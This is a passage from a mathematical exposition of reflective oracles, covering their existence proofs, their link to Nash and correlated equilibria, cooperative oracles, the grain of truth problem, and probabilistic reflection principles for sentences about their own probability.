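This argument relies on the strict inequalities. A number greater than p stays greater than p after any small enough change, but a number equal to p can fall below it. Suppose the rule required the answer 1 whenever eval(M) ≥ p, and take p = 1/2. If evalₙ(M) is 0.4, 0.49, 0.499, and so on, every query′ₙ(M, 1/2) is 0, and so is their limit. But evalₙ(M) converges to 1/2, where the altered rule requires 1, so the graph would no longer be closed. The map would also have no fixed point, because of the liar machine L. If eval(L) were at least 1/2, the oracle would always answer 1 and L would always output 0. If eval(L) were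 below 1/2, the oracle would always answer 0 and L would always output 1.

All the conditions hold, so f has a fixed point, which is a pair (query, eval) that is permitted as its own successor.

### From the fixed point to an oracle

Let O be the oracle that answers 1 to (M, p) with probability query(M, p). We still have to show that eval describes what the machines do when they run with this oracle. For every machine M and every whole number T,

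P(M outputs 1 within T steps) ≤ eval(M) ≤ 1 − P(M outputs 0 within T steps).

The proof is by induction on T. No machine has output anything after zero steps, so for T = 0 the claim is only that eval(M) lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the claim holds for T and every machine, and consider T + 1 steps of a machine M.

If M halts in its first step with output 1, then eval(M) = 1 and the upper bound is also 1. If it halts with output 0, then eval(M) = 0 and the lower bound is 0. If it halts with any other output, the bounds are 0 and 1. If M makes a deterministic step to N, its first T + 1 steps consist of this step and the first T steps of N. Both bounds for M therefore equal those for N, and eval(M) = eval(N).

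If M makes an oracle call, the oracle answers 1 with probability q, and its later answers are independent of this one. The probability that M outputs 1 within T + 1 steps is therefore

(1 − q) × P(N outputs 1 within T steps) + q × P(N′ outputs 1 within T steps).

By the induction hypothesis, this is at most (1 − q) × eval(N) + q × eval(N′), which equals eval(M) because the pair is a fixed point. The upper bound follows in the same way. A coin flip works like an oracle call with a known probability.

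As T grows, the inequalities become

P(M outputs 1) ≤ eval(M) ≤ 1 − P(M outputs 0).

If M halts with probability 1 and always outputs 0 or 1, the two ends are equal, so eval(M) is the probability that M outputs 1. The rules for query then become the two reflection conditions, so O is a reflective oracle.

### Machines that may never halt

If M may run forever, the ends can differ, and eval(M) lies between them. Suppose that M outputs 1 with probability 0.5, outputs 0 with probability 0.2, and enters an endless loop with probability 0.3. If the loop returns to the same state at every step, the only condition on that state's eval, c, is that c = c, so c can be any number from 0 to 1. The coin-flip rule then gives eval(M) = 0.5 + 0.3c, which lies between 0.5 and 0.8.

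The oracle thus treats M as if it always produced a bit. It divides the missing probability of 0.3 between outputs 1 and 0, and its threshold answers agree with the resulting probabilities. If c is 0.4, for example, eval(M) is 0.62, and the oracle answers 1 at thresholds below 0.62 and 0 at thresholds above it. An answer of 1 therefore doesn't show that M halts. For a machine that never halts, the oracle may always answer 1 at every threshold below 1.

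The machine that queries the oracle until the answer is 1 shows how this resolves the earlier jump. If x is the probability that the answer is 1 and e is the machine's eval, the rules require e = x + (1 − x)e, or x(1 − e) = 0. When x is above 0, e must be 1. When x is 0, the machine never halts and e can be any value in [0, 1], including 1, its limit as x decreases to 0.

Two machines with the same output probabilities can have different completions. Wyeth and colleagues point out that an oracle need not give the same completion to all machines that never halt. But the rules relate a machine's completion to those of the machines it turns into. If M flips a fair coin and then continues as N or N′, eval(M) is the average of eval(N) and eval(N′), whether or not N and N′ halt. Leike and colleagues consider this especially important for a universal machine, which chooses other machines at random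 and runs them.

Machines can also use the completed probabilities. Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor turn any machine M that may loop into a machine N that halts with probability 1. N starts a binary search for eval(M) and flips a fair coin after each question to the oracle. On heads it outputs the latest answer and halts, and on tails it continues the search. N asks two questions on average. The successive answers are the binary digits of eval(M), and N outputs the first digit with probability 1/2, the second with probability 1/4, and so on, so it outputs 1 with probability exactly eval(M). For the machine with eval(M) = 0.62, the digits begin 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, so N outputs 1 with probability 1/2 + 1/16 + 1/32 + … = 0.62 and 0 with probability 0.38. Each output is at least as likely as it was from M.

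This matters most for machines that predict a sequence bit by bit. If a machine loops with probability 0.1 at every bit, it finishes a ten-bit string with probability of only about 0.35. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) uses the completed probabilities to get a proper probability distribution over infinite sequences from every oracle machine. One machine with access to the same oracle can then combine all these distributions into a single predictor.

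### Fixing some answers in advance

Fallenstein and colleagues prove slightly more than the existence of a reflective oracle. Given any oracle O and any set R of queries, there is an oracle that meets the reflection conditions on R and gives the same answers as O on all other queries. To prove this, we change only the definition of query′(M, p) for queries outside R, setting it to the constant prescribed by O. All the checks still hold with these constants.

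Wyeth and colleagues explain how to use this theorem to choose among reflective oracles. They start with a set of machines whose queries are only about machines in that set, and find answers that satisfy the reflection conditions for all queries about them. They then let R be the set of queries about all other machines and apply the theorem to extend the chosen answers to a full oracle. The machines in the original set never use the new answers, so their behaviour doesn't change and the full oracle is reflective on every query. Wyeth and colleagues compare this to extending a set of linearly independent vectors to a basis.

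The repeating machine queries the oracle only about itself, so each of the values 0, 1/2 and 1 occurs in some reflective oracle. For a machine that never halts and makes no queries, eval can be any real number from 0 to 1. If such a machine takes input, an oracle can complete it differently on every input, so its completion can be any probability distribution over infinite sequences, depending on the oracle. No single oracle provides all of these distributions, because there are only countably many machines.

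### One cutoff or a free range

At a fixed point, the oracle's answers about each machine change from 1 to 0 at a single cutoff, eval(M). Wyeth and colleagues build this into their definition and call such an oracle a "step" reflective oracle. Leike and colleagues had used a looser definition with only two conditions:

- If M outputs 1 with probability greater than p, the oracle always answers 1.
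- If M outputs 0 with probability greater than 1 − p, the oracle always answers 0.

Fallenstein and colleagues derive the same two conditions in their Appendix B, although the oracle they construct also has a single cutoff. For machines that always halt with output 0 or 1, the definitions agree. They differ when a machine may loop, because the looser definition does not constrain the oracle's answers at thresholds between the two bounds.

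Suppose that M outputs 1 with probability 1/4, outputs 0 with probability 1/4, and loops otherwise. The looser definition does not constrain the oracle's answers at thresholds from 1/4 to 3/4. An oracle could always answer 1 at 1/4, 0 strictly between 1/4 and 1/2, 1 strictly between 1/2 and 3/4, and 0 at 3/4, and flip a fair coin at 1/2. A binary search then converges to 3/4 if the answer at 1/2 is 1, and to 1/4 if it is 0. Because this limit is random, Leike and colleagues define the completed probability as its average, which is 1/2 here. A step oracle could not give these answers, because they change from 0 to 1 as the threshold rises.

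The looser definition also allows a shorter existence proof that doesn't use eval. The probability that M outputs 1 within T steps depends on finitely many oracle answers and varies continuously with their probabilities. If M outputs 1 with probability greater than p, then for some T it does so within T steps with probability greater than p, and this remains true after a small enough change to the oracle. The same holds for output 0. So the two looser conditions define a map on tables of answers alone, and this map has a closed graph even though the output probabilities can change discontinuously with the oracle. But its fixed points need not have a single cutoff for each machine. According to Wyeth and colleagues, the looser definition also makes it slightly easier to prove that some reflective oracle is limit computable, but the definition is hard to extend to machines with more than two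 possible outputs.

### Larger output alphabets

An agent with three available actions needs machines that output one of three symbols, say a, b and c. If such a machine M always halts with one of these symbols, three auxiliary machines, one for each symbol, reduce it to the binary case. Each runs M and outputs 1 if M outputs its assigned symbol and 0 otherwise. But if M never halts, neither do the auxiliary machines, and a binary oracle may complete each of them separately. It could then give all three symbols probability 1, or all three probability 0.

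Wyeth and colleagues prevent this in their Appendix C by requiring the completed probabilities to add up to 1. Each of their queries also includes a symbol, and tests whether M outputs that symbol with probability greater than p. Each machine M must have cutoffs q_a, q_b and q_c that add up to 1, each at least as large as the probability that M outputs the corresponding symbol. The oracle returns 1 when p is below the symbol's cutoff and 0 when p is above it.

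For example, if M outputs a with probability 0.5 and b with probability 0.2, and loops otherwise, then q_a is at least 0.5 and q_b at least 0.2. The remaining 0.3 can go to the three symbols in any proportions. Since the cutoffs sum to 1, q_a can't exceed 0.8, so a separate upper bound is unnecessary. Without the constraint on the sum, all three cutoffs could take their largest values at once and add up to 0.8 + 0.5 + 0.3 = 1.6.

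In the proof, eval(M) is now a list of three nonnegative numbers that sum to 1, which is a point in the triangle used for Sperner's lemma. For larger alphabets, the triangle becomes a simplex, its higher-dimensional counterpart. The answers in query remain separate numbers between 0 and 1 because, at a fixed point, the cutoffs in eval already determine them, except exactly at the cutoffs.

The simplex is compact and convex, so the new space is too. The constraint adds only one thing to check, in the proof that f always has at least one value: eval′ must also lie in the simplex. If M halts with output a, eval′(M) is the corner (1, 0, 0). If M takes a deterministic step, eval′(M) is copied from a point already in the simplex. If M flips a coin or calls the oracle, eval′(M) is a weighted average of two points in the simplex, so it is in the simplex by convexity. If M halts without a valid output,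 eval′(M) can be any point of the simplex. The closed-graph check and the induction then work as before, for one symbol at a time.

Different machines sometimes need different alphabets, for instance when one chooses an agent's actions and another generates its observations. Wyeth and colleagues use a single oracle with one simplex for each alphabet. Separate oracles would not be enough, because each would have to answer queries about machines that consult the other. The symbol in a query determines which alphabet applies. If a machine that should choose an action outputs an observation, the oracle treats this as a failure to halt and redistributes the probability of that output among the actions.

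An earlier forum post, *single bit reflective oracles are enough*, keeps the binary oracle and encodes longer outputs as strings of bits. The machine takes the earlier bits as input and outputs the next one, so the oracle gives the probability of each bit conditional on those before it. Suppose the first bit is 1 with probability 0.6, and the second is 1 with probability 0.25 after a 1 and 0.5 after a 0. Multiplying along each string gives probabilities of 0.15 for 11, 0.45 for 10, and 0.2 each for 01 and 00. These sum to 1 without any further constraint because the oracle makes the two probabilities for each bit sum to 1.

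## Oracles, game equilibria and the choice among fixed points

At an exact tie, a reflective oracle may answer either way, just as a player who is indifferent between two actions may choose either. John Nash's proof that games have equilibria depends on this freedom. In a game with finitely many players and actions, each player's strategy assigns a probability to every action. Given the other players' strategies, a player has at least one best response, because expected payoffs vary continuously over a compact set of strategies. The set of best responses is convex, because any mixture of two best responses does equally well. The map from each list of strategies to all the lists of best responses also has a closed graph, because if a sequence of strategies and best responses to them converges, the limiting responses are best responses to the limiting strategies. By Kakutani's theorem, there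 is a list in which each player's strategy is a best response to the others. No player can gain by changing only their own strategy, so the list is a Nash equilibrium.

Fallenstein and colleagues prove that agents that use reflective oracles to make decisions play such equilibria, and that for some finite sets of queries one can obtain the oracle from an equilibrium.

### An agent that asks one question

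Suppose an agent must choose action 0 or action 1. A program W takes the action, simulates the agent's environment and returns an outcome, which a utility function maps to a number from 0 to 1. If the agent is uncertain about its environment, W first draws one of the agent's hypotheses at random. The agent follows causal decision theory, which evaluates an action by what it causes. Here, that means fixing the agent's output at 0 or 1 and leaving the rest of the environment as it is.

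The agent can't simply run W many times and compare averages, because W may contain other agents that are simulating it in turn. Fallenstein and colleagues instead define a machine E that runs W once with each action, subtracts the utility of action 0 from that of action 1, adds 1 and halves the result. It then outputs 1 with that probability. If U(0) and U(1) are the expected utilities of the two actions, then

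P(E outputs 1) = 1/2 + (U(1) − U(0))/2.

The agent puts the single query (E, 1/2) to the oracle, without running E, and takes the action that the oracle returns. E outputs 1 with probability above 1/2 exactly when action 1 is better, and below 1/2 exactly when action 0 is better. The two reflection conditions for this query therefore require the oracle to return the better action whenever one action is better, so the agent maximises expected utility if and only if the oracle is reflective on (E, 1/2).

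In their example, action 0 earns $20 and action 1 earns $15. If these amounts have utilities 1 and 0.75, E outputs 1 with probability 0.375, and the oracle always answers 0. If action 1 earned $19.99, with utility 0.9995, the probability would be 0.49975 and the oracle would still always answer 0. An agent with more than two actions can compare the first two, then compare the winner with the third, and so on.

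### Several agents in one environment

The same construction works if the environment contains other agents that choose in the same way. Each agent makes one oracle call and halts, so the machine E for one agent can safely run the others. Kleene's recursion theorem permits the circular references in their code. Let sᵢ be the probability that agent i chooses action 1. Applying the previous result to each agent shows that these probabilities form a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle is reflective on all the agents' queries.

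In Matching Pennies, let x be the probability that the first player chooses heads and y the probability that the second does. Winning has utility 1 and losing 0, and heads counts as action 1. The first player wants to match, so heads has expected utility y and tails 1 − y. Its machine E₁ therefore outputs 1 with probability

1/2 + (y − (1 − y))/2 = y.

Similarly, E₂ outputs 1 with probability 1 − x. If y were above 1/2, the oracle would have to answer 1 to the first player, so x would be 1. Then E₂ would never output 1 and y would have to be 0, a contradiction. If y were below 1/2, x would be 0 and y would have to be 1, again a contradiction. So y is 1/2, and the same reasoning gives x = 1/2. All the randomness in the players' choices comes from the oracle's answers, since neither player's program contains a coin flip.

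Now consider a coordination game. Both players receive 1 if both choose action 1, both receive 1/2 if both choose action 0, and otherwise they receive nothing. If the second player chooses action 1 with probability y, the first player's actions 1 and 0 have expected utilities y and (1 − y)/2. Action 1 is better when y is above 1/3. The game is symmetric, so there are three equilibria:

| Probability that each player chooses action 1 | Expected utility for each player |
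|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 0 | 1/2 |

Each of the three equilibria arises from some reflective oracle. We can construct this oracle by fixing the answers to the two players' queries at the equilibrium probabilities and extending them to a full reflective oracle, as in the previous section. The same argument works for every equilibrium of any finite game with two actions per player and rational payoffs. Both players in the coordination game prefer the first equilibrium, but reflectivity allows an oracle that always answers 0 to their queries as well as one that always answers 1.

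Classical game theory starts from an explicit list of players. With reflective oracles, an opponent is an ordinary part of the environment program, so the agent needs no separate theory of how opponents behave. The equilibrium comes from the oracle's consistency.

### From games back to oracles

If a finite set of n queries is closed and bounded, one can prove that a suitable oracle exists for it by applying Nash's theorem to a specially built game. The set is closed if the machines in its queries only make queries from the same set. It is bounded if there is a number B such that no machine ever makes more than B oracle calls. The machine that repeats a query until the answer is 1 violates the second condition.

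Under these conditions, the probability that a machine outputs 1 is a polynomial in the answer probabilities. The earlier machine, which asks about itself twice and outputs 0 only if both answers are 1, outputs 1 with probability 1 − x², where x is the probability that the oracle answers 1. In the game, a main player chooses the oracle's answer to this query. The payoff is the threshold, 1/2, for choosing 0, and should be 1 − x² for choosing 1. But players randomise independently, so a payoff containing x² requires two players who each choose 1 with probability x. The main player cannot be one of these two, because its payoff for choosing 1 must not depend on its own choice.

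Fallenstein and colleagues therefore add copy players, each with an auxiliary opponent. A copy wins 1 if its choice matches the auxiliary player's. The auxiliary player wins 1 if its choice matches the main player's and differs from the copy's. This variant of Matching Pennies forces the copy to choose 1 with the same probability as the main player. Let these probabilities be p for the copy and q for the main player. The auxiliary player wins with probability p(1 − q) by choosing 0 and (1 − p)q by choosing 1, and the difference is

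p(1 − q) − (1 − p)q = p − q.

If p were greater than q, the auxiliary player would always choose 0. The copy would then always choose 0 as well, so p would be 0, which is not greater than q. If p were less than q, both would always choose 1, so p would be 1, which is not less than q. Hence p = q.

The game for this machine has five players: the main player, two copies and two auxiliary players. The main player earns 1 − x² by choosing 1 and 1/2 by choosing 0, so x is 1/√2 at equilibrium, as found earlier. In general the game has n(2B + 1) players, and the main players' probabilities at any equilibrium give an oracle that is reflective on the whole set. The proof needs only the finite-dimensional theorem, and any method for finding Nash equilibria can also be used to find these oracle answers.

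### Distributions over oracles

Existence theorems leave open which equilibrium the oracle should produce. This choice is hard to study partly because the set of reflective oracles is not convex. For example, when a machine repeats the oracle's answer about itself, the probability that the oracle answers 1 can only be 0, 1/2 or 1. Jessica Taylor's post *a correlated analogue of reflective oracles* replaces this set with a convex one.

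In her version, an oracle is a table of definite answers, drawn at random as a whole. Each machine queries the oracle to learn which of several options has the highest expected value, given the answer that the machine receives. A distribution over tables is reflective if every answer with positive probability is correct. The existence proof applies Kakutani's theorem to tables whose entries are drawn independently, but other reflective distributions can have correlated entries.

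In the coordination game, for example, the table could give both players a 1 half the time and a 0 the other half. A player who receives a 1 knows that the other player did too, so choosing 1 is right, and the same holds for 0. Each player's expected payoff is 3/4. Independent answers could not produce this mix, because if each answer were 1 with probability 1/2, that probability would exceed the cutoff of 1/3 and the oracle would have to answer 1 every time.

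Game theorists call such an arrangement a correlated equilibrium, and Taylor's distributions for a game correspond exactly to its correlated equilibria. They form a convex set because any mixture of two reflective distributions is also reflective. Conditioning the mixture on an answer gives a mixture of the two conditional distributions, or just one of them if the answer has zero probability in the other. The answer has the highest expected value under each conditional distribution, so it also does under their mixture.

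Convexity also helps when the game changes. Suppose each player earns 1 for matching the other, plus a bonus θ for choosing action 1. When θ is below −1, the only equilibrium is for both to choose 0, and when θ is above 1, it is for both to choose 1. Between these values, both are equilibria, and so is a third in which each player chooses 1 with probability (1 − θ)/2. This probability falls as θ rises, so the third equilibrium does not lead gradually from the first to the second, and any rule that picks one Nash equilibrium for each θ must jump somewhere.

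The map that sends θ to the set of all reflective distributions needs no such jump. Its values are nonempty and convex, and its graph is closed because reflectivity consists of weak inequalities between quantities that vary continuously. An agent could therefore apply Kakutani's theorem again to reason about how its own policy affects the equilibrium.

Taylor's construction covers only finitely many machines, all of which must provably halt. A machine's question also must not depend on the distribution of its own answer, which excludes the liar machine and the repeating machine. The convex set contains every Nash equilibrium and all mixtures of them, so there is even more to choose from.

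### Cooperative oracles

In *Cooperative Oracles*, Garrabrant (2017) proposed a way to choose among fixed points. The motivating example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which a player might earn 2 if both cooperate, 1 if both defect, 3 for defecting alone and 0 for cooperating alone. Defecting earns more whatever the other player does, so agents that choose best responses always defect, even though both would earn more if both cooperated. If each player is instead programmed to cooperate with the same probability as the other, every common probability c from 0 to 1 is a fixed point. Each player's expected payoff is then 1 + c, which is highest at c = 1, the fixed point Garrabrant wants the oracle to select.

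The natural criterion is Pareto optimality, which requires that no available alternative makes someone better off without making someone else worse off. It excludes nothing when applied to all machines at once, because for every machine with a utility function there is another with the opposite one, so any gain for the first is a loss for the second.

A later post in the *Cooperative Oracles* series therefore counts only players involved in the game. One player depends on another if it queries the oracle about that player, or about a third player who depends on that player. An alternative is a stratified Pareto improvement for a player if that player gains, nobody it depends on loses, and nothing changes for players who do not depend on it. A bystander who wants the two prisoners to defect no longer matters, because the prisoners never query the oracle about the bystander.

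With finitely many players, an outcome with no stratified improvements always exists. To find one, we start with a group whose members depend only on each other, choose a Pareto optimum for them, fix their behaviour, and repeat the process with the remaining players. With infinitely many players, there may be no such outcome. For example, in a chain that is endless in both directions, each player could depend on the one before it and want to output 1 with as high a probability as possible. A player may choose any probability if its predecessor's is 0, but otherwise must take half of its predecessor's. Positive probabilities would therefore double at each step backwards, which can't continue forever because they can't exceed 1. So either all the probabilities are 0 or there is a first positive one. In both cases, some player has probability 0, as do all its predecessors, and could raise its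 own probability to 1. Later players might lose from this, but their losses don't count under the definition of a stratified improvement.

The post's remedy is to accept limits of outcomes that are optimal for each player. For any given player, an outcome is optimal if the positive probabilities start with a 1 far back in the chain. As that starting point moves further back, every player's probability converges to 0. So the weakened criterion accepts the outcome where everyone has probability 0, although almost any change would help someone.

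The notion of dependence is also sensitive to tiny changes in utility. A commenter on the post lets the bystander award 10⁻¹⁰ units of utility to one prisoner or the other. Each prisoner's utility now depends on the bystander's action, so the bystander's preferences count again and every common probability of cooperation becomes optimal. The reply concedes the point and calls the problem unsolved. Even among involved players, Pareto optimality may not settle the choice. In an example from *Cooperative Oracles*, the first player always cooperates, and the second accepts any outcome in which the first does so. All such outcomes are Pareto-optimal, because the second player gains by defecting more often but the first loses.

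Turning a selected outcome into an actual oracle raises a further obstacle. Kakutani's theorem can be applied to players' strategies only if each player's set of possible responses is convex, and the set may not be convex if a player's freedom comes from how the oracle answers at ties. Suppose player A outputs 0 or 1 by flipping a fair coin, and player B asks the oracle whether A outputs 1 with probability above 1/2. This is a tie, so the oracle may answer 1 with any probability x. If the answer is 0, B makes move 3. If it is 1, B repeats the query and makes move 1 if the second answer is 1 and move 2 if it is 0. The three moves then have probabilities x², x(1 − x) and 1 − x. At x = 1/2 these are 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, and at x = 1 they are 1, 0 and 0. The midpoint of these two responses is 0.625, 0.125 and 0.25. Giving move 3 probability 0.25 requires x = 0.75, but then move 1 has probability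 0.5625 instead of 0.625, so no oracle produces the midpoint and the set is not convex.

The known way around this is to require each player's strategy to vary continuously with the others' strategies. That excludes the best-response player in Matching Pennies, who switches abruptly when the opponent's probability of heads crosses 1/2. The mirroring players in the prisoner's dilemma meet the requirement and have a continuum of fixed points, but a small change can leave mutual defection as the only one available to the oracle. This happens if one player cooperates with probability 0.01 less than the other, or never cooperates when that would be negative.

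*Distributed Cooperation* reports a procedure that finds a Pareto-optimal equilibrium of the desired kind for any finite number of players and moves, and credits the original idea to researchers at MIRI. Garrabrant stopped the series because a coauthor was preparing a paper, but a reader who asked about the paper years later could not find one.

### The grain of truth problem

So far, the players have known the whole environment, including each other's code. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied repeated games in which players start with only probabilistic beliefs about each other's strategies. They proved that play eventually comes close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game if each player plays optimally given its beliefs and gives some positive probability, a "grain of truth", to the strategies the others actually use.

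It is difficult to find a large class of strategies for which such beliefs are possible. The players' beliefs must cover every strategy in the class, and the class must contain an optimal response to those beliefs. The class of computable strategies does not work, because an optimal response to beliefs that cover all of them is generally not computable, so the other players' beliefs would leave it out.

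A small class of strategies can contain best responses to its own members, as in Kalai and Lehrer's example of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each strategy in the class cooperates until some fixed round, or forever, but defects permanently once the opponent defects. A player who expects such an opponent to start defecting in round 10 does best by defecting from round 9 onwards, which is another strategy in the class.

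Wyeth and colleagues use the class of all strategies that a machine with access to a given reflective oracle can carry out. It contains every computable strategy and is closed under optimal response, for three reasons:

- Since the oracle completes the output probabilities of machines that may not halt, a list of all machines gives a list of genuine strategies.
- A machine with the oracle can combine all these strategies into one mixture that also belongs to the class. If the mixture gives an opponent's true strategy a weight of 1/1000, it gives every history at least 1/1000 of its true probability. In total, however long the game lasts, the mixture's predictions then cost at most about 10 bits more than perfect knowledge of the strategy would.
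- A machine with the oracle can carry out an optimal response to the mixture. It can estimate the value of each action as precisely as it likes, but no finite precision reveals an exact tie. It therefore compares two actions with a single query at threshold 1/2, as the agent in the one-question construction does.

Kalai and Lehrer's theorem then applies to any computable repeated game. When players of Matching Pennies care almost only about the current round, their play approaches 1/2 heads and 1/2 tails. The oracle supplies the randomness when a player's options are tied. A Bayesian player always has a deterministic optimal strategy, but that strategy may lie outside the class.

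That is also why John Nachbar's impossibility theorem does not apply to the class. The theorem shows that, in a broad range of repeated games, no class of strategies can meet four requirements at once: players learn to predict each other, the class is closed under simple changes such as renaming actions, it contains good responses, and for every randomised strategy it also contains a deterministic one that only takes actions to which the randomised strategy gives some minimum probability. The oracle class fails the last requirement. One of its strategies uses the oracle in round t to find out what the t-th machine on the list will do, and then does the opposite. Every deterministic strategy in the class is somewhere on the list, so there is a round in which it takes an action to which this contrary strategy gives zero probability.

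Dean Foster and Peyton Young proved another impossibility result by adding small random real numbers to the payoffs. Exact ties then have probability zero, so rational players do not randomise. In Matching Pennies, this means they cannot both predict each other and play optimally. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their framework does not allow perturbations by arbitrary real numbers. They add that because the oracle has freedom in how it completes non-halting machines, it can adjust the values in the players' beliefs until two actions are exactly tied.

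If the players don't know the game either, they may never learn enough by playing optimally, because a player can believe that experiments are too dangerous to try. For this case the proof uses Thompson sampling, where a player draws one possible environment at random according to its current beliefs, plays optimally for it over a stretch of rounds, and then draws again. The probability that each player is playing a nearly best response tends to 1, even if the players don't know at first that others exist.

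Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein published this result for unknown games in 2016 as a solution to the grain of truth problem. According to Wyeth and colleagues, who include Leike and Taylor, the 2016 paper did not correctly state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. It suggested that an oracle could satisfy Kalai and Lehrer's conditions but did not construct the class of strategies. It also claimed that every player must know that the others are Bayesian, but this knowledge is unnecessary.

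The same class is also useful for a single agent that predicts itself. Self-AIXI, a theoretical agent proposed in 2023, predicts its future actions from a model of its own behaviour instead of planning them, and chooses the current action that leads to the best predicted result. The original analysis assumed that the agent's actual policy was among those its self-model could represent, but did not give a class of policies for which this is true. Wyeth and colleagues prove that it is true for the oracle class. They leave open another assumption of that analysis, about behaviour in situations that the agent would not normally reach.

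### One oracle for everyone

All these results assume that the players consult the same oracle. A reflective oracle is correct about machines that use it, but may be wrong about machines that use a different one. In the coordination game, suppose the first player's oracle always answers 1 and the second player's always answers 0. Both oracles are reflective, and each player responds optimally to what its own oracle predicts about the opponent, but the players choose different actions and receive nothing. Two oracles could be built to answer correctly about each other's users, but their answers would have to come from one joint fixed point, so they would effectively be two parts of a single oracle.

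This makes the derivation of Nash equilibrium less surprising. In classical game theory, one has to explain why all players expect the same equilibrium, but here the common oracle already determines it. Wyeth and colleagues acknowledge that a reflective oracle selects a commonly known fixed point, and that equilibria arise naturally only insofar as it is natural to give the players a common oracle. In defence of the model, they point out that some reflective oracles are limit computable, which makes the assumption about beliefs at least distantly plausible for real players. People also have roughly comparable computing power, and their reasoning about each other's reasoning has to stop somewhere. A reflective oracle is one model of how it might stop, but Wyeth and colleagues call the assumption of a shared oracle critical and doubt that it is realistic.

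The learning results depend less on the choice of oracle than the behavior of the one-question agents does. Whichever reflective oracle defines the class of strategies a player considers possible, that class includes every strategy computable without an oracle. The player's beliefs therefore contain a grain of truth about any opponent who uses such a strategy. This guarantee does not extend to an opponent whose choices depend on a different oracle's answers. That opponent's strategy may lie outside the class, and then no amount of observation is certain to correct the player's predictions.

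## Sentences about their own probability

By the diagonal lemma, for every rational number p there is a sentence G that is provably equivalent to the claim that G's probability is below p. The liar machine is the analogous program. A reflective oracle only has to answer questions about machines, but an assignment of probabilities to sentences must also respect the logical relations between G and all other sentences, including those about probabilities.

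Tarski's theorem rules out the case where every probability is 0 or 1 and matches the truth. *Non-standard Models of Arithmetic 15* (2020) calls the theorem a direct transcription of the liar paradox. MIRI's excerpt from *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013), by Christiano and colleagues, describes two standard responses to it. One is to discuss the truth of a language's sentences only in a separate metalanguage. The other is to treat the liar sentence and similar sentences as neither true nor false. Christiano and colleagues use probabilities instead. They object that the second response leaves many useful sentences undefined and that the language has no predicate to test which sentences are undefined.

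### A principle with open intervals

Let T be a consistent theory in a language L that can express facts about arithmetic and rational numbers. Adding a function symbol Pr to L gives a larger language L′. Inside L′, Pr(φ) stands for the probability of φ (strictly, of the sentence with φ's code number). Outside the language, P(φ) is the probability that φ actually has. The aim is for P to give accurate probabilities to sentences about Pr when Pr is interpreted as P.

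P must also be coherent, meaning that there is a probability distribution over complete theories under which, for every sentence φ, P(φ) is the probability that the theory contains φ. A complete theory is a consistent set of sentences that contains either φ or ¬φ for every φ. *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* explains how to generate a theory at random from such a P. The procedure goes through all sentences in order and, whenever the choices so far leave a sentence undecided, adds either it or its negation, with the probabilities that P gives them conditional on those choices. The finished theory contains φ with probability P(φ).

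No coherent P can satisfy the natural requirement that P give probability 1 to "a ≤ Pr(φ) ≤ b" whenever a ≤ P(φ) ≤ b. To see this, take the sentence G with p = 1, so that G is equivalent to Pr(G) < 1. If P(G) = 1, then setting a = b = 1 gives probability 1 to Pr(G) = 1, and so to ¬G, which contradicts P(G) = 1. If P(G) < 1, take a rational b strictly between P(G) and 1. Then Pr(G) ≤ b has probability 1, and so does G, which contradicts P(G) < 1.

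Christiano and colleagues avoid the contradiction by using open intervals. Their reflection principle is that, for every sentence φ of L′ and all rational a and b,

if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < Pr(φ) < b) = 1.

If P(φ) = 1, for example, then "0.99 < Pr(φ) < 1.01" has probability 1, but "Pr(φ) = 1" may not. P assigns probability 1 to true sentences that give its own values to within any positive margin, but not necessarily to true sentences that state those values exactly.

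The principle must cover sentences that contain Pr. An early draft stated the theorem only for sentences of L, and a reader of Yudkowsky's announcement, *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, noticed that an assignment with only the values 0 and 1 would then satisfy it trivially. The authors corrected the statement, and the existing proof already supported the corrected version. This version is not trivial, because the sentence G with p = 1/2 cannot have probability 0 or 1. If P(G) were 0, then Pr(G) < 1/2 would have probability 1, and so would G. If P(G) were 1, then Pr(G) > 1/2 would have probability 1, and G would have probability 0.

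### Why such a P exists

The existence proof uses the infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem. There are countably many sentences, so P is a point in the infinite-dimensional cube. Let A be the set of all coherent assignments that give probability 1 to every axiom of T. This set is nonempty, because some complete theory contains T, and assigning all the weight to that theory gives a member of A. It is convex, because the average of two weightings of complete theories is another such weighting. It is also closed, because coherence amounts to equations that each involve finitely many sentences, such as P(φ) = P(φ ∧ ψ) + P(φ ∧ ¬ψ), and these equations still hold in the limit. As a closed subset of the cube, A is compact.

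The map f sends P to the set of all Q in A that assign probability 1 to the true interval statements about P, meaning that Q(a < Pr(φ) < b) = 1 whenever a < P(φ) < b. P is a fixed point, meaning that P is in f(P), exactly when it satisfies the reflection principle.

The set f(P) is never empty. Any finite set of the true interval statements about P confines finitely many values of Pr to open intervals, and some choice of rational values satisfies them all. The axioms of T don't mention Pr, so they don't conflict with this choice. Any proof of a contradiction would use only finitely many statements, so the whole infinite list is consistent with T. Some complete theory therefore contains T and the list, and putting all the probability on that theory gives a Q in f(P).

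The set f(P) is convex because if two assignments both give a statement probability 1, so does any weighted average of them. The graph of f is closed because the inequalities are strict, as in the proof for reflective oracles. If Pₙ converges to P and a < P(φ) < b, then a < Pₙ(φ) < b for all large enough n. For these n, every Qₙ in f(Pₙ) gives "a < Pr(φ) < b" probability 1, and so does any limit of the Qₙ.

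For G with p strictly between 0 and 1, the possible values of Q(G), plotted against P(G), form a step function with the jump filled in. If P(G) is below p, every Q in f(P) gives probability 1 to Pr(G) < p, so Q(G) = 1. If P(G) is above p, then Q(G) = 0. If P(G) = p, the interval statements place Pr(G) arbitrarily close to p without determining whether it is below p, so Q(G) can be any number from 0 to 1. At a fixed point, P(G) must therefore equal p.

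### Infinitesimals

Yudkowsky's example is the sentence G: "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%." Here P(G) = 0.3. Since G is equivalent to Pr(G) < 0.3, P assigns probability 0.3 to Pr(G) < 0.3 and 0.7 to Pr(G) ≥ 0.3. P also assigns probability 1 to Pr(G) lying between 0.2999 and 0.30001, and does the same for every narrower interval around 0.3 with rational endpoints.

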